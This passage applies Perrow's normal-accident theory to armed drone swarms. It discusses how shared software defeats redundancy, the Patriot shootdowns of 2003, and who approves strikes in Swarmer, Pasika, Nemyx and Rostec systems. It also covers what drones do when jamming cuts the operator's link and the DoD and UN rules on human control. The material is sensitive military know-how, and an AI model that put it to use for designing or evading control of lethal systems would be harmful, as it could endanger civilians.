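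The model treats every failure as the worst kind, and the 10 percent limit comes from tests with only ten robots. The model also suits wheeled robots better than drones, since a drone whose motors fail usually falls out of the formation and stops holding it back. The nearest equivalent in the air is a drone that flies and transmits normally but has wrong information, like the stuck drone that pulled its neighbours to a false position.

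A swarm's tolerance for faults depends as much on its task as on the type of fault. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) includes a simulated swarm of 25 robots that had to deliver items in a fixed order, which is one of Perrow's signs of tight coupling. The swarm tolerated two robots that could not pick anything up and three that could not communicate, but not even one that could not deliver, because every later item had to wait. It had the same number of spare robots in each case, but they were no use once a missing delivery blocked the sequence.

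*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) reports more encouraging results. Its robots arrange themselves under a lead robot, which the researchers call the brain. When the lead robot failed in tests with real robots, another replaced it. In simulations with 65 robots, the swarm reorganized after heavy losses in every trial, and those losses could include the lead robot. This is good evidence that a swarm can have a leader without depending on one particular robot. But the robots in these tests failed outright, which was also the easier case for Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm.

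Switching off a faulty robot is a common remedy, but the stopped robot can get in the way of the others. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated groups of five, ten and twenty robots that fetched items through an open arena or along narrow corridors. Robots that had shut down in the corridors sometimes blocked them completely. In almost all cases, robots that instead returned to base for repair at the first signs of wear did as well as or better than those that shut down only after a fault. In one version, the robots could find their position only through a chain of neighbours leading back to the base. Five robots were generally too few for this, because they stretched the chain to its limit and got stuck. A swarm's tolerance for losses depends on how far it exceeds the minimum number for its task, and that minimum may be hard to know beforehand.

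### The same software in every drone

Winfield and Nembrini argue that swarms are robust partly because a fully distributed system has no common-mode failure point, meaning no central command that everything else depends on. That claim about failure points is reasonable for the faults they studied, such as a broken motor in one robot, but not for design errors, which identical drones share.

A short calculation indicates how much this matters. Suppose each of N drones has a chance p of failing on a mission, and the failures are independent. The chance that all of them fail is p^N, which for ten drones and p = 0.1 is one in ten billion. Now suppose there is also a chance q that the mission meets some condition that defeats the shared software, such as an unusual glare or a particular jamming signal. The chance that all the drones fail becomes

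q + (1 − q)p^N

If q is 0.01, the result is about one in a hundred, and no number of extra drones with the same software can bring it below that, because they all have the same flaw.

Scharre argues that a whole fleet of identical weapons could make the same mistake in the same way, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of human soldiers would. People can share an error too. The operators at Three Mile Island had all learned the same wrong lesson about the pressurizer. But even people with the same training vary more than copies of a program do.

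The white paper from TII warns that a failure can cascade across a swarm, and proposes that drones check one another's observations. If one drone's camera is faulty, its neighbours can expose the error. But if every drone runs the same recognition software and mistakes the same ambulance for a military truck, the check will confirm the mistake. The rule that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones doesn't help when every member is faulty. Designers could install different software on different drones, but they would have to write and test several versions, and the drones would sometimes disagree when the swarm needed a quick answer.

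Coordination also gives a swarm weaknesses that separate drones lack. Kallenborn points out that an enemy can attack a swarm by jamming messages between its drones or exploiting flaws in its control algorithms. If people coordinate all the drones' actions themselves, the enemy can still jam the pilots' links but has no coordination between drones to disrupt.

### Accidents with an enemy present

Scharre applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons, which he defines as weapons that select and engage targets on their own, and concluded that they too will have accidents sooner or later. The risk is greater in war because an enemy will try to hack a weapon, feed it false data or exploit its predictable reactions, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. People also have less information and less time in war.

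His main military example is the American Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile, the electronic identification that should have caught the error did not work, and the operator accepted the classification and approved the launch. The Army then kept its batteries on standby. On 2 April one of them detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to readiness, unaware or forgetting that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, and investigators could not establish why the missile had followed that aircraft.

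These were two of only eleven Patriot engagements in the campaign. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past sixty batteries, so the system had perhaps millions of chances to make such a mistake. A swarm in which every drone classifies what it sees would also have very many chances.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues instead that the trouble often begins years earlier, when contractors design software with little advice from the soldiers who will use it. It applies this explanation to the 2003 shootdowns as well. In an earlier case, a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the last days of the Gulf War. Its software lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. The system was complex and tightly coupled, yet technical specialists understood the fault and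 had written a correction. They gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long.

Perrow's own standard supports part of this reply. According to *Accidents, Normal*, no one does anything seriously wrong in the typical system accident. But a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system involved in the Tornado's loss had performed badly in many training exercises, so that shootdown looks more like a preventable failure. The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory better because it combined a false missile track, a misunderstood setting and a hit that nobody could explain.

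The reply is weaker as an objection to the dilemma itself. As at Three Mile Island, an engineer's knowledge does not help the crew if the engineer is elsewhere. Involving soldiers early in the design of swarm software would probably remove many faults and make the rest easier to recognize. That would reduce a swarm's complexity, but someone would still have to work out the remaining surprises.

### Early warning or military adventure

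*Accidents, Normal* lists weapon systems among the complex and tightly coupled systems that the theory covers. But Perrow's chart places early warning in that group and "military adventures" among loosely coupled systems. A drone swarm can resemble either, depending on what it is doing.

A swarm that spends hours searching an area is like an expedition. The drones can wait, turn back or search in another order, and a mistaken report leads to little more than a wasted flight. When the same swarm reports an approaching attacker and the commander has seconds to respond, it is much more like a warning system, because the commander has to act on indirect information and nobody can reverse the use of force afterwards.

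A swarm's commander is worse off in one respect than the officers who watch for nuclear attack, because those officers can check an alarm against information that doesn't come from the system that raised it. NORAD dismissed its false alarms by checking satellites and radar that worked separately from the faulty equipment. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged from his general knowledge of war that a real first strike would involve more than five. He correctly reported a malfunction, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Ten drones with the same camera and software provide no more evidence than one drone on a question that their software gets wrong, so their commander needs some other source to check them against.

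A mistake by one drone does far less damage than a nuclear launch. The swarm's commander can also hold back the other drones if the radio link still works and they have somewhere safe to wait.

An armed swarm that searches for targets and then attacks them can therefore move from loose to tight coupling within minutes while remaining complex. I expect it to face the full dilemma during the attack, when there is least time to deal with it. Other swarms may never face it. The table lists an example swarm for each cell of Perrow's chart and the authority that his first two premises would require for it.

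| Placement | A swarm that would fit | Authority it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and loose | Widely spaced drones that photograph separate strips of land and can land at any time | Either centralized or decentralized |
| Linear and tight | Drones in close formation on a fixed route, using a control method that engineers have proved for that formation | Centralized, largely through rules that designers set beforehand |
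| Complex and loose | An unarmed swarm that searches a large area, shares its findings and redistributes its tasks | Decentralized |
| Complex and tight | An armed swarm that attacks moving targets near friendly troops or civilians while the enemy jams its radios | Centralized and decentralized at once, which is Perrow's dilemma |

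## What the human commander of a swarm decides

In the swarms that companies and armed forces flew in 2025 and 2026, a person usually approved the target, and software decided which drone would attack it and when. The human commander of a swarm therefore makes fewer decisions than the word "command" suggests. The commander's role depends on who chooses the target, who assigns the drones, who can stop the attack, and what the drones do when they lose contact with the operator.

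A swarm's commander is rarely senior. He may be a low-ranking soldier with a tablet a few kilometres behind the front line, giving orders to all the drones. Perrow expected headquarters to provide the overview and front-line operators to provide the diagnosis, but a swarm's operator may have to provide both.

### Approving a target that a drone has found

Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that coordinates many types of drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a night attack by three drones on a Russian position. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said that the operator marks out a search area and orders the attack once the drones locate a target. One drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The other two, large quadcopters that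 can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line, decide themselves when to release them.

The operator decided whether to attack, but the drones timed the release of each bomb. He relied on the scout's video, in which software had already marked the target. If the software marks a farmer's shelter as a dugout, the operator has to notice the mistake in the same video. A single order from him can release up to fifty bombs.

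The phrase "one operator" leaves out part of the crew. An officer who uses the software told Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the Ukrainian defence industry, that a standard mission needs a planner, an operator and a navigator, instead of the nine people needed without the software. Kupriienko gave the same figures to Defense One (2025). If both numbers refer to the usual three drones, the software has reduced the crew from three people per drone to one, which is still far from one person commanding many drones. Other units have flown up to eight drones, and the company has tested 25.

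Rostec, Russia's state-owned defence corporation, describes a similar division of work. In April it announced that it had tested a swarm of loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack, against practice targets (Rostec, 2026). According to the Vietnamese news site Soha's report on the announcement, one operator could control ten drones at once. The drone that found a target sent its coordinates to the others, and the whole group attacked after the operator confirmed the target. A neural network recognized targets, set the order of attack and chose which drone would record the result.

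Ten may be the system's capacity rather than the number of drones that flew. In March the Russian news site www1.ru (2026) reported a test of the same family of drones in which only three aircraft flew and found a mock armoured vehicle. After the operator confirmed the target, one drone stayed back to film the result, then flew to the target too. Both accounts rely on the developers' statements. Confirming a mock vehicle on a proving ground is also easy, because the operator knows in advance that the only vehicle there is the target.

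### Sending drones to targets that the operator has chosen

Another Ukrainian company, Sine Engineering, leaves more of the work to the operator. With its Pasika ("apiary") system, he selects places on a map and launches several drones, which fly there without getting in one another's way. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist, explains that the drones then circle and exchange radio messages until the operator orders them to strike targets he has identified. He can switch between their cameras while he looks for a target, according to MEXC's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a repost of a Forbes article by David Hambling.

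The company's founders told Hambling that Pasika is not an autonomous swarm. It is a borderline case, since the drones avoid one another but do not divide up the targets. Its main advantage for command is that the drones can circle, which lets the operator postpone his decision for as long as the batteries last. A Ukrainian National Guard operator told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have been too fast for individually flown drones. His account is more useful than the company's claim of a three- to fivefold gain in efficiency, though he is only one user.

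Nemyx, made by the American company Auterion, leaves more to software after the operator has chosen the targets. Auterion (2026) announced in January that one operator had used three drones with live warheads to destroy three targets at the same time at Camp Blanding in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorized force, and the software handled navigation, formation, spacing and the final approach. iHLS, an Israeli defence technology site, adds that the operator selected the targets on a screen and that every drone runs the same software and sends the others its position, its status and the target it has taken. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told The Economist that the drones attack in order of priority and that if one drops out, another takes over its target.

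A person could easily have matched three drones to three targets, because there are only six ways to do it. With twenty drones and twenty targets there are about 2.4 billion billion ways, and the best one changes whenever a drone crashes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* cites a report by the defence publisher Janes that Nemyx had already controlled a swarm of twenty in a US Army exercise in Hawaii. The operator gives up little authority by leaving this assignment to software, as long as he has approved every target on the list.

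The Florida test is better documented than the Russian ones, because the Pentagon released its own video of drones hitting targets in quick succession. But the video is poor evidence of how much the operator had to do. It's also unclear whether the operator was a soldier or an Auterion engineer. According to Auterion's page, American service members observed the operation, but according to the version in the trade magazine Defense and Munitions, they conducted it. A soldier's success would be better evidence that troops can command such a swarm than an engineer's.

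### Describing the result and leaving the targets open

The Pentagon wants commanders to be able to give much broader orders. In January 2026 it opened a competition, worth up to $100 million, for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Jamison (2026) reports in *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator* that the software is supposed to turn a commander's intent, whether spoken, typed or entered by touch, into coordinated action by many vehicles while preserving human oversight. One operator would command a mixed fleet, including vehicles not built to work together. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the sponsoring offices, said commanders should be able to state in plain language the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want.

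An order of this kind might be "keep vehicles off the bridge until dawn, and do not fire north of the river". It names no target or drone, so the software would have to work out which drones to send, where they should wait, and perhaps which vehicles count as trying to cross. It is unclear whether a person would still approve each strike, and the commander's role depends heavily on this. An operator who approves each strike does much the same job as Swarmer's operator, with a better way of giving instructions.

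The Orchestrator is still a plan and a set of prototypes. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, published later in 2026, reports that evaluators test each entry live, partly to see whether it reduces the operator's workload, and that vendors who fail a round drop out. The Pentagon intends to publish the results when the competition ends.

### Who decides what

The table gives the answers for the five systems. "Maker" marks an answer whose only source is the company or government body behind the system.

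| System | Who chooses the target | Who assigns the drones | Who can stop the attack | What happens when the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | Software marks it and the operator orders the attack (maker) | The crew launches scouts and bombers, and the bombers settle their own timing | The operator, who can reportedly abort a mission | The drones can go on coordinating (maker). Whether they would still attack is unclear |
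| Pasika | The operator, from the drones' video | The operator, by sending drones to zones | The operator, while the drones circle | The drones can still navigate under jamming (maker). What they do without any link is unclear |
| Nemyx | The operator, on a screen | Software, by priority (maker) | The operator, until he authorizes force. Afterwards unclear | Each drone goes on with its task |
| Rostec's swarm | Software recognizes it and the operator confirms it (maker) | A neural network (maker) | The operator, by not confirming. Afterwards unclear | Unclear |
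| Orchestrator (planned) | The commander states effects and limits. Approval of single targets is unclear | Software, from the commander's order (maker) | The operator, who supervises the vehicles (maker) | Unclear |

All four systems that have flown require a person's final approval before an attack. That person can prevent an attack by doing nothing, which is a safe and simple form of control. The table offers much less reassurance about the time between approval and impact.

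### When the link fails

Jamming is routine in Ukraine, and drones there can increasingly carry on without a pilot. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, machine vision lets a drone memorize a target's image and stay locked on even if the target moves. Ukraine developed such drones partly because jamming was cutting the signal before ordinary ones could reach their targets. Nemyx extends this ability to groups of drones. If they lose all contact with the operator, each drone tries to finish its own task, according to the Polish technology site Chip.pl.

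Kupriienko defines a true swarm as one whose members each know everything about all the others and can make decisions independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. Such a swarm would keep working if jamming cut its operator's radio link. But an order to stop would have to travel over the same link, so the commander may be unable to stop the swarm while the jamming lasts.

Russia's V2U attack drones attack in a queue, and the colour of each drone's wings marks its place. The red one might attack the most important target, the orange one the next, and so on. If a drone sees the one ahead of it miss, it takes over that target. The Economist notes that a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it will follow. Even an operator who drew up a sensible list of targets may have no way to correct the order.

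Designers have three main options for a drone that has lost its operator:

- It can break off and circle, land or fly home. This is the safest for bystanders, but the enemy then needs only a jammer to stop every attack.
- It can finish the attack that the operator approved. The attack then survives jamming, but the situation at the target may have changed.
- It can look for a new target. The operator has then chosen only the area and the kind of target.

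The risk of finishing an approved attack grows with the drone's distance from the target. If the operator approves a strike when the drone is two kilometres from the target and flying at 20 metres per second, the drone takes 100 seconds to arrive. In that time a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.4 kilometres, so an ambulance that was well out of view when the operator gave the order could be beside the target when the drone hits it.

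A designer could reduce this risk by letting approvals expire. If the drone breaks off when it still has no link thirty seconds after the approval, the car can travel at most about 400 metres before the approval lapses. The operator would then have to approve strikes when the drone is no more than 600 metres from the car, and a jammer with a longer range would defeat the attack. No time limit avoids both problems, so somebody has to decide beforehand how much risk to bystanders is worth accepting to make the attack harder to jam.

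A drone that breaks off always needs a safe fallback, like the extra circuit an aircraft flies after an aborted carrier landing. The fallback must start automatically when no message arrives.

### Responsibility for the use of force

Perrow gave speed and overview as the reasons for central authority. Armed forces have another reason, which he did not discuss. When someone dies in an attack, a court or a superior must be able to establish who decided on the attack and whether that person acted lawfully.

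The law of war gives these duties to people, and the rules would make no sense applied to a drone, which cannot stand trial. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Commanders can be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and did not try to prevent or punish them.

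In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against autonomous weapons by imagining an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. If the system had learned from experience, its programmers could not have predicted the decision. The officer who sent the aircraft did not order the bombing and could not have controlled it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the bombing, and that it is wrong to fight with weapons for which this is true.

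The most common reply is that the officer accepts responsibility by sending a weapon he knows may go wrong, as an artillery officer does when a shell may land off target. Sparrow thought this unfair to the officer, because a stray shell is an accident in carrying out the officer's choice, whereas the aircraft Sparrow imagined makes a choice of its own. The reply seems adequate for the swarms in the table, because an operator chose or confirmed each target and the drones chose only the timing and the route. It is weaker for a drone that loses its link and searches for a new target, or for an order that specifies only the effect to be achieved.

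Responsibility justifies a narrower kind of central authority than Perrow had in mind. It requires an identifiable person to authorize force, but that person need not be at the top, and several operators could each be responsible for a few drones. A commander who is responsible for approving every strike may still have no better information about the situation than the drones' software has.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. They absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. One of her main cases is the crew at Three Mile Island. A swarm operator who approves a target that software has marked, from video that software has selected, could be in the same position. Requiring his approval is therefore only a partial safeguard, and its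 value depends on how well he can judge what he approves.

### The US directive and the UN talks

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that the United States and its allies keep a human in the chain of decisions that leads to a strike, but for the United States this is a practice that the directive does not require.

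In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government explained that human judgment can mean involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. This reading allows for the Orchestrator, whose commander would decide all four in general terms.

Other parts of the directive are more specific, and several apply directly to swarms:

- A weapon should finish its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it should break off or ask the operator for further instructions.
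- Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- An uncrewed weapon that relies on an operator to select targets must not select new ones when it loses contact with him.
- Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, before development and again before troops receive them.

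Nemyx appears consistent with the rule on lost contact. Each drone continues towards a target the operator selected, and a drone that replaces a lost one takes a target from the same list. The rule on limits is harder to satisfy. A jammed drone cannot ask for instructions, so it must recognize on its own when its target has left the intended area and break off. A swarm that searched for new targets after losing contact would count as an autonomous weapon. The directive would not forbid it, but it would normally need the senior review.

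The word "appropriate" is the weakest part of the directive because it sets no minimum. Defenders of the directive can fairly reply that a single minimum would not suit both a missile defence system that has seconds to fire and a drone that can circle for twenty minutes. The directive binds only American forces, so it does not apply to Russian or Ukrainian swarms.

International rules are less advanced. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Their current task is to work out elements of an agreement, which may or may not be binding, before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In early October 2026 there was still no treaty on these weapons. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block a result that most others want.

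Drafts that the group discussed in 2025 call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states would put into practice partly by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. More than 150 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject in late 2025, but the United States and Russia, whose swarms appear in the table, voted against it.

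### Setting limits instead of directing

The American paper of 2018 and the Geneva drafts treat command partly as setting limits. On this view, a commander controls a swarm if he decides where it may operate, for how long and against what, even if he directs none of the drones and approves none of the strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, also relies heavily on limits. In 2021 it recommended that states restrict the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons, and use them only where no civilians are present. But it also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and said that people should supervise the rest and be able to step in and switch them off in time.

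Limits have two advantages over direct control. They still apply when the radio fails, because the drones store them on board. A larger swarm also doesn't need more of them, since one boundary on a map can apply to three drones or three hundred. Commanders already work this way with people when they state their intent and let subordinates choose the methods.

Some limits are much easier for a drone to obey than others. To stop after twenty minutes, it needs only a clock. To stay south of a river, it must determine its position, which is harder when the enemy jams satellite navigation. Pasika's drones then navigate by signals from nearby radio units, and one of Sine's founders concedes that this method is not accurate to the centimetre. The operator would therefore have to draw the boundary some distance from a hospital instead of along its fence.

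"Attack only military vehicles" is a different kind of limit, because the drone has to recognize a military vehicle to follow it. If its software mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, the drone will attack the ambulance despite the limit. Limits on time and place still hold when the recognition software is wrong, so a commander can rely on them most. But confining a swarm to a small enough area and a short enough time makes it safe largely by preventing it from doing much.

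Limits, like a procedures manual, cover only the situations their author expected. If refugees start to cross an area the commander believed was empty, an attack there will be wrong even though the swarm is within its limits. Somebody has to notice and be able to call the drones back. Limits can replace much of the direction a commander gives, but they cannot safely replace the commander's power to stop an attack.

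### The sceptics

Some specialists doubt that the swarms in use have changed the commander's job much. The British defence think tank RUSI proposes the plainer name "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation for the current technology. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to an extent, but that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

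Kupriienko told Defense One that Ukrainians had conducted more than 70,000 operations with Swarmer's software, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor later reported more than 100,000. These figures measure how widely the software has spread. They are compatible with RUSI's judgment about swarms because an operation that uses the software need not be an attack by a coordinated group.

Communication is one reason swarms remain small. If every drone must know everything about all the others, as Kupriienko's definition requires, one round of updates takes six deliveries of information among three drones, 600 among 25 and 9,900 among 100. Broadcasting reduces the number of transmissions because several neighbours can hear the same one, but relaying messages across a large group increases it again. Early Swarmer missions overloaded their networks, according to Straight Arrow News. Some Ukrainian analysts told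 The Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because these networks are hard to scale up.

Cost is another reason. Andriy Chulyk of Sine Engineering estimated that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night drone that locks on to its target at the end. The figures come from Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, named for a Ukrainian unit that has put a raid of five bombers under one pilot. Two Ukrainian drone companies recommend different approaches, and each sells the products it recommends. Sine argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law prefers to add the locking device to cheap existing drones, which he says makes them two to four times more effective.

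At Chulyk's prices, one swarming drone costs about as much as three or four piloted ones. The swarm is worth the extra cost only if it destroys correspondingly more targets or saves enough pilots. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so saving pilots may matter more than destroying more targets.

The sceptics are probably right about the scale of today's swarms and the number of people they still need, but these facts are weaker evidence about who holds authority. Three people may run a mission in which software marks the target and chooses when to attack, while one person running another mission may pick every target himself. The present scale is also not a safe guide to the next few years. Savanevskyi prefers cheap drones today, but The Fourth Law wants its drones to find targets, drop bombs, take off and land without help, which would let a swarm carry out a whole mission with minimal supervision.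 The commander of such a swarm would mainly set limits beforehand and decide when to call off the mission.

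## Whether onboard algorithms supply the decentralization Perrow called for

If a commander mainly sets limits and decides when to call off a mission, the drones' software makes nearly all the other decisions. A swarm might then combine goals set by one person at the top with on-the-spot decisions by the units closest to events, which Perrow thought hardly any organization could do.

Perrow wanted local decisions because he thought people close to a failure could make sense of it. A drone that applies a fixed rule to its own sensor data decides locally, but it supplies the decentralization Perrow called for only if it can also make sense of a failure that the rule's designer did not expect.

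### The case that swarms escape

The first argument that onboard algorithms escape Perrow's dilemma is that a drone's software can respond to a neighbour's swerve in a fraction of a second, before a person has noticed it. Drones that run the same program also do not work against each other. Unless someone updates only part of the fleet, their practices do not drift apart as those of the helicopter and fighter crews over northern Iraq did. An engineer can load the same premises into a hundred drones in an afternoon, whereas the shared culture Weick described takes years to form.

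The argument is strongest on faults. The crew at Three Mile Island had to understand what was wrong because they could not do without the reactor, whereas a swarm can do without a drone. When one drone's messages disagree with all the others, its neighbours can ignore it and share out its work, whether the cause is a frozen computer, a cracked lens or an enemy hacker. On this view, a swarm does not need local diagnosis at all.

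Engineers have built rules of this kind. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) deals with faults that come and go, such as a satellite signal that fades among buildings. The robots hold a formation by passing position information along a chain that starts at a leader, and each robot finds a backup route to the leader in advance. It then compares the information from the two routes and runs a statistical test of whether a fault would explain the difference better than ordinary noise. If so, it relies on the backup until the fault clears. In tests with formations of twenty robots, the method caught most faults, raised few false alarms and kept the formations together.

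Other rules redistribute the work. In one experiment in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), a search-and-rescue swarm lost some of its robots, and the others took over their searching, message relaying and rescue tasks.

### Failures that nobody listed

Designers write an onboard algorithm's rules beforehand, so the algorithm is like the procedures manual that Perrow counted as central authority, except that the drone cannot disregard it. A swarm with fixed rules therefore has distributed control, but its designers hold much of the authority. This suits tight coupling because the response is ready before the trouble starts. It does not provide local diagnosis, which by definition deals with problems the procedures do not cover.

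Onboard rules do not cover every failure, and research on failures in robot swarms has had large gaps. O'Keeffe reported in 2025 that studies of fault tolerance in swarms had ignored the gradual wear of sensors and motors, although it is a very common cause of failure in real robots. Oğuz and colleagues knew of no earlier method for intermittent faults in swarms. Tests also tend to start from a list of expected failures. In the example in *Swarm Performance Indicators*, the researcher picks the most likely ways for a robot to fail and tests each one separately. The search-and-rescue experiment treated failed robots as missing, and its designers described it as a representative test that could not guarantee how the swarm would perform in the worst case.

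Perrow was concerned with combinations of failures. The crew at Three Mile Island could have handled any of the four failures alone. A defender of the escape argument can reply that methods now exist for both gradual wear and intermittent faults, and that the list of known faults will keep growing. But even with a sound rule for each of twenty faults, designers would still face 190 possible pairs and 4,845 possible groups of four. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, but testing every group of four for one hour each would take more than six months around the clock.

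The safeguards can also interact with one another. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated small robots that follow one another by sight. One stopped robot can hold back the whole group, as in Bjerknes and Winfield's tests. A moving robot has trouble noticing a stopped neighbour, because its camera image mixes its own motion with everyone else's. The researchers therefore made each robot pause occasionally to look around. But a paused robot resembles a broken one, so they kept the pauses short and added randomness to how robots treat a neighbour they suspect is faulty, to limit the harm from any one mistake. The swarm then stayed in order despite severe faults. The rule worked because its designers had foreseen the trouble it would cause. Sagan, whose later work is cited in *Accidents, Normal*, argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good.

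Fault detection has also led engineers to restore some centralization. Oğuz and colleagues explain that intermittent faults are much easier to detect in a centralized system or a fixed network than in a swarm whose links keep changing. They therefore gave their robots a temporary hierarchy with a replaceable leader, following *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*. Their tests assumed that the leader had no fault. Each robot compares information from two routes, but both end at the leader, so if the leader sends a wrong position, the two copies agree and the test misses the fault. Perrow expected those closest to a failure to understand it soonest, but a nearby drone with a narrow view and few neighbours may be poorly placed to detect it.

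### Drones in a queue

Russia's V2U attack drone may already operate without contact with a commander. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other outside link. An enemy therefore has no control signal to jam, but nobody can correct the drones.

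V2U drones attack in an order marked by wing colour, and The Economist's article in The Straits Times warned that a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn. In a hypothetical example not taken from the article, the red drone is assigned an anti-aircraft gun, the orange drone a radio mast and the yellow drone a truck. Smoke hides the red drone from the orange one. The red drone may have hit the gun, crashed or turned away, or it may still be flying behind the smoke. The orange drone's camera detects only that no red wings are in view, so its rule must give the same response in every case. If the rule treats the red drone as finished while it is still flying, the orange drone dives at the mast. The yellow drone detects this and dives at the truck, and the gun, which is still working, fires at both. The attack has happened in the wrong order, although no part has failed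 and each drone has followed its rule.

According to CSIS, when air defences destroy one drone, the others reportedly take evasive action and then regroup. Under that rule, a cloud of smoke that hid one drone could scatter the whole group.

A pilot in the orange drone's place could ask over the radio, circle once or climb to look over the smoke. Each would give him evidence for choosing between several explanations, which is how a diagnosis starts. Designers could program the drone to climb, but only if one of them had anticipated smoke. Pilots are not reliable at diagnosis either, as the Black Hawk shootdown showed.

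Evidence about the V2U is thin. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says only that the drone "may have a swarm capability", according to Ukrainian reports, and CSIS calls its reading of the wing markings inferential. But the weakness is plausible in any group that coordinates by sight. Shefi and colleagues found that blocked views and misjudged distances disturbed their simulated swarms even when every robot was working properly. The V2Us reportedly fly at staggered heights to keep one another in view, which would reduce the problem.

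An incident in May 2025 is more troubling. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites the Ukrainian commentator Serhii Flash, who said that seven of the drones circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then reportedly dived at cars and people in the market place. CSIS reports that seven V2Us left a planned mission that month after detecting vehicles and civilians, and treats this as a decision the drones made as a group. If so, they had the local freedom Perrow wanted for operators, but not the understanding that was his reason for wanting it. But a person may have chosen the target, since V2Us from that summer carried modems and Calibre Defence reports that an operator could fly the drone by video link.

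### One wrong map

Excluding a faulty drone works only if the others are right. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence believes the V2U navigates by comparing camera images with terrain photographs loaded before the flight. Calibre Defence notes that this kind of navigation can be unreliable where fighting has changed the ground.

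Suppose ten drones carry the same photographs, and a planner has attached the wrong coordinates to the photographs. Every drone then calculates that it is 200 metres further south than it is. The commander has forbidden attacks north of a road because a village begins there. A drone 150 metres north of the road, above the houses, calculates that it is 50 metres south of the road, where attacks are allowed.

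The drones cannot find this error by comparing notes. Each drone's estimate of a truck's position contains the shared error b, which is 200 metres, and a small error of its own, e. When two drones compare their estimates, the difference is

(b + e₁) − (b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The shared error cancels out, so no comparison between them can reveal it. Averaging doesn't help either. If the drones' own errors are independent and typically 30 metres, the average of N estimates has a typical error of

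√(b² + 30²/N)

The position error is about 202 metres for one drone and 200 metres for a hundred. The small errors average out, so the hundred drones agree closely on a position that is 200 metres wrong.

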